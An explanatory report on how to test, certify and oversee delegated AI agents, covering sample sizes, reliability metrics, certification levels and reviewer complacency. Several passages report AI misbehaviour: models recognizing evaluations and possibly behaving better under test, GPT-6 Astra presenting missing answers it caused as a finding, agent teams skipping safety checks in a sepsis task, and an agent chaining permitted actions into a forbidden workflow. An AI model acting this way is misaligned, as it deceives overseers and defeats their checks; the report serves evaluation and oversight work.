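Near misses are errors that a safeguard stopped. If the payment system blocks 30 attempts to refund an order twice, the agent has made 30 mistakes that cost nothing. Such mistakes are common enough to count and may reveal a weakness before it does any harm. A low count is harder to interpret, because the agent may be behaving well or the safeguard may be missing errors. Testers should submit some double refunds themselves to check whether the safeguard blocks them.

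### Long tasks and repeated runs

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

Testing the steps separately saves no work. By the rule of three, demonstrating a 99.98% success rate per step takes about 15,000 steps without an error, the same number as in 300 complete tasks of 50 steps. Testing complete tasks also avoids the assumption that steps are independent, which is often false. An agent may notice an early mistake and repair it, or it may base the next 40 steps on it.

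Repeating a task also shows how consistently an agent succeeds. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 90% of them has only about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. This matters for an agent that faces the same kind of request every day.

An agent with a 90% average may also succeed nine times out of ten on every task, or it may always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. The second kind of agent is much easier to delegate to, because the organization can find the tasks it fails and exclude them from the agent's domain. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

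Repeated runs do not replace additional cases. If the shop runs 60 requests five times each, it has 300 results but only 60 different requests. If the agent behaves identically every time, the repeats add no evidence, and the bound is 5% instead of 1%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, divided into four groups, that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

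| Group | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes still varied in the newest models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with failures and formats; many still did worse after rewording |
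| Predictability | Whether the agent's reported confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved; the separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Accuracy rose over 24 months, but overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only a little. Its gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and varies more in which one it uses.

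For delegation, the most useful of these abilities may be separating successes from failures. Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence in every refund decision and gets 97% of them right. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the shop find the 3% that an employee should check. If the agent were less confident in most of its wrong decisions, the shop could send low-confidence decisions to an employee and leave the rest to the agent.

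The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has the same problem, since it equals 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one with high-severity violations in 2%. A bank would want to know which kind of agent it had, so it should look at probability and severity separately.

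These results describe broad patterns, and a shop cannot use them to certify its own refund agent. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Even a perfect score on 26 tasks would leave an upper bound of about 11% on the error rate. Wrong answer keys can also distort a shop's own test. If the shop's limit is 0.5% and 1% of its answer key is wrong, most of the errors recorded for an agent that meets the limit will be mistakes in the key.

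### Drawing the test cases

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Wiesbrock shows how much this matters with the example of software that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure there is 90.7%. Both testers worked carefully but got the wrong figure because their samples did not match that ratio.

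Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the description of the domain. The tester first lists the things that can occur and their properties, which divides the domain into classes of similar cases. The tester then gives each property a frequency and notes any dependencies, such as warmer weather in summer. Software uses these to calculate the probability of each class and draws test cases according to those probabilities. The tester should keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within it. This can rarely be done fully, but Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough frequencies worked better than covering all combinations equally.

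Wiesbrock developed the method for recognition systems and demonstrated it on automatic trains, where somebody has to estimate how often each combination of track, weather and signal occurs. The shop can find its frequencies more easily by counting past requests.

The shop can also reweight an old test to match its real mix of requests. Suppose it tested 500 routine requests and 500 disputed ones, and the agent made one error in the first group and 25 in the second. The raw error rate is 2.6%. But if only 5% of real requests are disputed, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.44%. More than half of the expected errors come from the disputed 5%, so the manager may prefer to leave disputes to employees. She would still need more tests, because one error in 500 routine requests gives an upper bound of about 0.95% on the error rate for those requests.

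A good average can also hide poor performance on one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a train must not miss a person on the track more than once in 100 million cases. Its detector misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, the average roughly meets the limit. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately, and each group needs its own full sample. A shop concerned about customers who write in a second language would need 600 error-free cases from them alone.

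### Running in parallel and choosing a human baseline

The most natural test sample is the shop's own live requests. In a parallel run, the agent decides how it would handle each request, but software keeps its decisions from taking effect. Employees handle the same requests as usual, without seeing the agent's answers. At 20,000 requests a year, the shop would collect the 1,551 cases it needs in about four weeks.

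Where the two decisions differ, a senior employee should judge them without knowing which came from the agent. She should also review a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. A parallel run cannot test the payment, because no money moves. It is also a poor test of long conversations, because the customer answers the employee's questions and never sees the agent's.

The parallel run also gives the employees' error rate, which the manager may want as a baseline. She has to choose which employees to compare the agent with, because tired staff in the week after Christmas set a lower standard than the two best people in the department. Whichever she picks, the same judges should grade the employees and the agent on the same cases. If employees err in 1% of cases and the agent in 0.5%, a test would need about 4,700 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting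 the difference.

Some evaluations compare an agent's work with work that a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from human judges who made this comparison on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. This standard is sensible for creative work, which has no answer key, but it does not show how much damage the failures would do.

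Matching human performance may also be too low a standard. An employee who misreads the refund policy affects her own cases until a colleague notices, whereas an agent that misreads it affects all 20,000 cases.

### When more cases do not help

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for a test that differs from real use. If the shop tests its agent in March, it will see few of the gift returns that arrive in January, in which the person asking for the refund often isn't the person who paid. Reweighting the results helps if the test included some gift returns, but if it included none, the shop has no evidence about them and should leave them outside the domain until it has some.

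Correlated errors make a sample smaller than it looks. Suppose 1,000 requests come in groups of 20 about the same product. If the agent misunderstands one product's warranty, it will probably get several requests in that group wrong. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 requests count as only about 208. If the agent made no errors, the bound is about 1.4%, not 0.3%.

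Correlated errors also matter after the test. A shop can absorb 100 wrong payments spread over a year more easily than 100 in an afternoon, although the yearly rate is the same. And if a second copy of the same model checks the first, it would be wrong to multiply their 1% error rates to get one error in 10,000, because both copies are likely to misread the same cases.

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better during it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A language model can learn to recognize tests even if nobody designs it to. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use far better than chance, though less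 accurately than people.

If the agent is more careful when it suspects a test, 10,000 test cases will give a precise estimate of its error rate under testing, which may be lower than its error rate in real use. Parallel runs reduce this danger because they use real requests. For constructed scenarios, testers can copy the format, spelling mistakes and odd details of real messages, and avoid names like "Test User". They can also compare the agent's error rates on constructed and real cases of the same kind, since an unexplained gap suggests that the agent can tell them apart. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real situation for a test, as when Anthropic's models dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

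### From benchmarks to real work

An organization may hope to save effort by relying on test results from elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to each other's work.

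In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

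Epoch repeated the comparison in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Ranking highest on benchmarks was therefore not enough to show that a model could do this work without correction.

Eleven tasks are too few for precise rankings, and research work is more open-ended than handling refunds. Still, the pattern fits what Brand and Burnham concluded about three benchmarks of office work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on these benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but they found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole job.

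Epoch did hand over one task, basic chart-making, which it now partly automates. It removed the task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. That success rate is enough for this task because a person sees the chart before publication.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, with the standard test software. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reports that different software brought the same model close to a perfect score. A vendor's result is therefore weak evidence of how a customer's deployment will perform unless both use the same set-up.

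### From reading to changing things

Evidence also tends to be less complete for agents with more authority. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 sources on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look up information or diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change a network's configuration, and for those that keep making changes and checking the results themselves.

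The review also separates direct evidence about AI agents from evidence drawn from elsewhere. Network engineers have long had software that checks whether a proposed change would cut off part of a network. The software's good record is a reason to have it check an agent's changes before they reach the network, but that record doesn't show that any agent has worked safely with such a check in place.

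An operator who wants to let an agent change a router's settings needs tests of the change itself, including cases where it fails halfway and someone has to restore the old settings.

### From one agent to a team

A team of AI agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe when working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers who all used the same model as the single agent. In one task, they built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No agent or team could do both, so each had to choose between safety and savings.

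With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task would have predicted how well its teams did on the other.

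The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, team members were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted the news task less well. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

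Safety improved most reliably when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the job and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A bank that adds a reviewing agent to a tested team should therefore test the new team as a whole before assuming the reviewer has made it safer.

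## Who certifies, and what a certificate says

The manager of the online shop can watch her staff test the refund agent, but her customers, her insurer and her payment processor cannot. For them, a test result is only as credible as the organization that signs it, and that organization may have reasons to want the agent to pass.

### Four possible certifiers

| Certifier | What it can see | What it gains from a pass | What it risks if it is wrong |
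|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organization | Its own settings, permissions, logs and customers, but little about the model's training | An earlier launch and lower costs | Its own losses, and claims from customers |
| Developer | The model, its training and its failures elsewhere, but often not this customer's settings | A sale | Its reputation, and claims that its contracts may limit |
| Paid independent assessor | Whatever the client agrees to show | A fee, and perhaps repeat business | Its reputation, and claims that depend on the contract and the country |
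| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand, if it has the staff to read it | Nothing directly, though politicians may press for a quick answer | Public blame, though the law often shields it from claims |

The deploying organization knows the most about what its agent can do. A developer's certificate for the product can support a certificate for the deployment but cannot replace it, as Hsu and colleagues point out.

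An organization that certifies its own agent deserves more trust when it is the one that suffers from the agent's mistakes. When the refund agent pays the wrong person, the shop loses money, so the manager has good reason to test honestly. But when the agent misses an injury complaint, most of the harm falls on customers. The shop could reasonably certify the payments itself and have an outsider check how the agent handles injury complaints.

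An assessor chosen and paid by the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the plants to measure their pollution tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The same arrangement could work for AI agents, but it would need an organization to run the fund.

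A public authority could not examine every refund agent in a country. It can do the most good by focusing on agents whose mistakes could badly hurt people who never chose to deal with them.

### Liability

Under British law, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the car, is already responsible for driving offenses committed while a car drives itself. Soder, Smakman and colleagues explain in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) that an insurer compensates victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

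Soder and colleagues propose the same principle for AI agents. Users would bear most of the liability while they control the agent, and developers would bear more as that control shrinks. The principle is hard to apply when different companies supply the model, the software around it and the tools. Companies that deploy AI also often bear the legal burden because they have little bargaining power. The shop should therefore read its vendor's contract before relying on the vendor's certificate.

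A certifier's liability can be just as unclear. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A contract with an assessor should state what the assessor must inspect and who can make a claim if the assessor does the job badly.

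### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues call their version of a certificate an Agent Reliability Profile. Its format is the same no matter who vouches for it, but each profile carries one of three levels of assurance.

| Level | What happens | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the organization's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent | This is what the organization believes it has deployed |
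| 2, validated | The organization tests the agent in its own environment and keeps records that allow others to repeat the tests | The agent had no critical control failure in the organization's own tests |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests and signs a report | Someone outside the organization found the same |

Even Level 1 can reveal problems. If a bank's policy gives the agent read-only access but the agent's credential also allows changes, the Profile records the conflict. At Level 2, testers find out what the agent can really change.

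The levels are grades of the evidence, not of the agent. An agent that only looks up office phone numbers may never need more than Level 1. An agent can do mediocre work and still have a Level 3 Profile, as long as it meets every floor.

A separate benchmark flag shows that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, with hidden scenarios that change over time. This makes results comparable between organizations, which could help a small bank choose between two vendors. But the shared environment differs from the bank's own, so the flag adds no assurance about how the agent will behave at the bank. Hsu and colleagues expect the shared environment to be the hardest and most expensive part of their plan and have scheduled it last.

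### The lowest level counts

An organization can have different levels of assurance for the four parts of its claim: the autonomy tier (*T*), the domain (*O*), the action classes (*A*) and the controls (*C*). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

*L*(headline) = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C)

The bank's agent for money-laundering alerts might have these levels.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Level |
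|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | An assessor examined the approval logs and tested whether analysts notice planted errors | 3 |
| Domain | The bank tested whether the agent hands over cases outside its domain | 2 |
| Action classes | An assessor tried to make the agent close cases and contact customers | 3 |
| Controls | The bank's documents describe them, but nobody has tested them | 1 |

The headline is min(3, 2, 3, 1) = 1. An average would give 2.25 and hide that the controls may exist only on paper. Using the minimum also encourages the bank to work on its weakest part. If the bank tests its controls, the headline rises to 2, but more work on the autonomy tier would not change it.

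The rule's drawback is that levels of 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 produce the same headline, although the evidence is very different. The Profile therefore lists all four levels, and a customer should ask for them.

### What to write on the certificate

A full Profile names the deployment, its owner and the issuer. It also gives the scope of the claim, the floors, the test results, the exclusions, any unresolved problems and the changes that would void it. Each important entry shows whether someone measured it, checked it against the settings, took it from a document or simply vouched for it.

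Such details stop a certificate from sounding better than its evidence. To make a decision about the refund agent, an insurer would need a description like "three wrong payments in 1,551 randomly chosen requests; 95% upper bound 0.5%; tested in March by the shop's own staff; gift returns excluded". "99.8% accurate" could describe the same test, but it would not give the insurer enough information to decide.

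The Profile covers operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer law and cybersecurity to other frameworks. An agent with a valid Profile could still refuse more refunds to one group of customers than to another, so anyone who calls an agent "certified" needs to say what it is certified for.

### Certificates that other agents can read

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The levels come from their own scale, on which the user's role shrinks from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest.

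To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is similar to a safety case but argues that the agent will not exceed a given level of autonomy. A third party, which Feng and colleagues suggest could be a government agency, nonprofit or company, would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The agent's metadata would include the certificate so that other developers and agents could read it.

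The certificates could help people build teams of agents. In a team made up only of Level 1 agents, all of them would wait for instructions, while agents in an all-Level 5 team might communicate so little that people would find the team hard to steer. An agent could also check a certificate before delegating a task. The shop's agent might pass a large refund only to an agent certified to ask a person before paying, though the certificate would not show whether that agent handles refunds well.

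The method for testing autonomy is still only an outline. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then more direct help, until it reaches that rate. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level.

This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without asking for approval. An agent that can't complete a task without help may still attempt it without asking. To check whether an agent respects the limit, testers would have to tempt it to skip an approval.

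Other agents also need to know that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent's login credential should refer to its Profile. A bank's payment platform could then confirm which agent is calling and that it is not allowed to move funds.

### Current standards and guidance

In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues wrote that no published standard specified how to state a deployed agent's permissions, autonomy, context and containment in a testable form. They have an interest in saying so because they propose to fill this gap, but their account of the main existing documents supports the claim.

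The closest thing to a certificate for AI agents is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Accredited outside auditors can certify that an organization has a sound management system, but that does not cover how any particular agent behaves. Good procedures make good agents more likely, but an audit of procedures can miss a faulty product. TÜV's checks on the quality system of PIP, a breast implant maker, did not reveal what was in the implants.

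In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk management practices for those systems. This gives banks more flexibility but makes it harder for them to know what examiners will expect from an agent.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a framework called SAFR in July 2026. It describes software that checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action and keeps a log that reveals tampering. Such software can stop a forbidden payment, but an outsider would still need evidence of how well the agent handles permitted ones.

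The US standards agency NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative whose priorities include security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability. The work on identity would help the payment platform match an agent to its certificate.

### What independence requires

Two leading AI developers recently gave outside evaluators closer access to their work. These evaluators assess the developers' models and safety practices and don't certify agents for customers, but a certifier would need similar access.

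Evaluators used to see mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is insufficient for three reasons. A model may do harm inside the company before its release, the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring, and models may recognize when they are being tested. Similarly, an assessor who saw only a demonstration of the bank's agent would not see its credentials, its logs or the analysts who approve its work.

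In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but critics told NPR that the actual terms were much narrower (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the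 company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Interviews matter because employees know about problems that nobody has written down. An assessor of the bank's agent should be able to ask analysts which of its recommendations they have stopped reading.

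Evaluators also need the right to publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR 2026). The finding did not establish that the risk was high, but a company that has to publish its reviewer's doubts has a reason to build a better argument.

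The value of that right depends on the limits on redaction. Under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

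The right to report redactions proved useful in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing, so readers knew they had to take much of the argument on trust.

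METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and computing credits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its employees have close friends at AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR disclosed the social ties, and its critical review shows that they do not prevent criticism. The concern about access remains, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner.

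The assessor's findings must also affect the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies give them little weight. Staged delegation can give the findings weight by making the agent's authority depend on certification, so that the bank's agent cannot close alerts until an assessor has signed the certificate.

### Delay and empty certificates

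Certification can take so long that the result is soon out of date. The Profile for the bank's alert agent lasts a month, and the shop would need about four weeks just to collect 1,551 requests. If certification had to start over for every new model, an agent might rarely have a valid certificate. Delay also does harm when the automated system is better than the people it would replace. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do.

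Hsu and colleagues propose matching the effort of certification to the risk. They intend Level 1 to be cheap enough for every agent in a bank and reserve Level 3 for the riskier ones. On platforms where employees build their own agents, an assessor could verify the shared safeguards once instead of separately for each agent. They also argue that adoption is already slow because outsiders cannot easily judge agents, and that a serious incident could lead to crude regulation if no shared framework exists.

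These benefits are still predictions. Hsu and colleagues plan to measure the effort on real deployments, and would consider stopping if Level 1 Profiles took too much effort or did not help anyone make decisions. That is a sensible condition for any certification scheme, because a form that never changes a decision only adds delay.

Certificates can also become a formality if nobody checks much before signing. Organizations and vendors have an incentive to describe their agents favorably, for instance by claiming human approval when people approve without thinking. Hsu and colleagues would classify agents from their logs and treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled. They leave open who would qualify as an independent assessor and whether a central registry should check a sample of Profiles.

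The Gujarat experiment suggests that such spot checks are worth their cost, as are assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund. A customer can also ask a certifier how many agents it has refused. If it has refused none, its clients' agents may all be good, or its standards may be too low. Repeating a few of its tests would be a cheap way to find out.

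## Keeping human reviewers effective in the middle stages

In the middle stages of delegation, the agent does most of the work while a person approves its actions or waits to take over. Any certificate for such an agent depends partly on that person's attention, which is harder to test than software because it changes from hour to hour. Attention also tends to fade as the agent improves, since a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

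### How a better agent can give worse results

If an agent makes errors at rate *e* and its reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the share of cases that still go wrong is *e* × (1 − *c*). If the online shop replaces its refund agent with a better one, but the employees who approve the payments gradually stop reading them, both *e* and *c* fall.

| | Early agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
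| Share of errors that employees catch | 80% | 10% |
| Requests that end in a wrong payment | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| Wrong payments a year, out of 20,000 requests | 80 | 90 |
| Errors caught a year | 320 | 10 |

The new agent makes a quarter as many errors, but the shop loses slightly more money. Employees also accomplish much less for their effort. At a minute per request, they spend about 333 hours a year preventing ten wrong payments worth at most $500.

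These catch rates are invented. The better agent would still reduce losses if employees caught more than 20% of its errors, so the danger is real only if inattention can push the catch rate that low.

### Watching and taking over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why human oversight might fail. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

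Taking over is also difficult, because skills decline without practice and machines usually fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than normal. She also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act at once.

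*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments on complacency, which is checking an automated system too little, and automation bias, which is following its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

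Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been consistently reliable were worse at noticing its failures than those whose system had varied in reliability. People monitored the engines well when that was their only task. Refund desk staff who approve payments between phone calls work under the conditions that produce complacency.

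### Regaining control of a car

At Level 3 of driving automation, a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to do this in non-emergency situations in a motorway simulator. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 220 meters in 6.1 seconds and more than 900 meters in 25.

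Drivers may still drive badly for a while after taking the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found in another simulator that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. Most people can respond in that time, but some will not yet be driving well.

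A well-known failure of a human monitor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

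The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash. It suspended road tests afterward and resumed them that December with two people in each car. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An employee whose name is on every approval could likewise take the blame for reviews that nobody could have done properly.

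Some developers had already decided to avoid the middle levels. In 2013 Google filmed employees trying out a highway driving system that required them to stay alert. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2017 that the videos showed people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The company stopped work on systems that hand control back to a person and aimed for cars that need no driver. Ford also planned to skip Level 3, but Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, closed in 2022, and Ford turned to Level 2 and 3 systems. Skipping a level avoids the problem of inattentive drivers, but the developer has to build a much better machine before it can sell anything.

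### What people miss when they review AI agents

Recent experiments show similar lapses in people who review AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

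An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Reviewers' effectiveness also depends on what the approval screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. It copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't followed the earlier steps. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction.

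| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

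Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, in a test where half the requests were forbidden. Real reviewers see far fewer bad requests, which probably makes them less careful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirms an older finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

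Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the website Hyrax reports that when testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands, they stopped only 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a reason to publicize such results, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic checker as the default. Still, the results suggest the 10% catch rate in the shop's example is plausible.

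Expert reviewers catch more errors but still miss many. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarized in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

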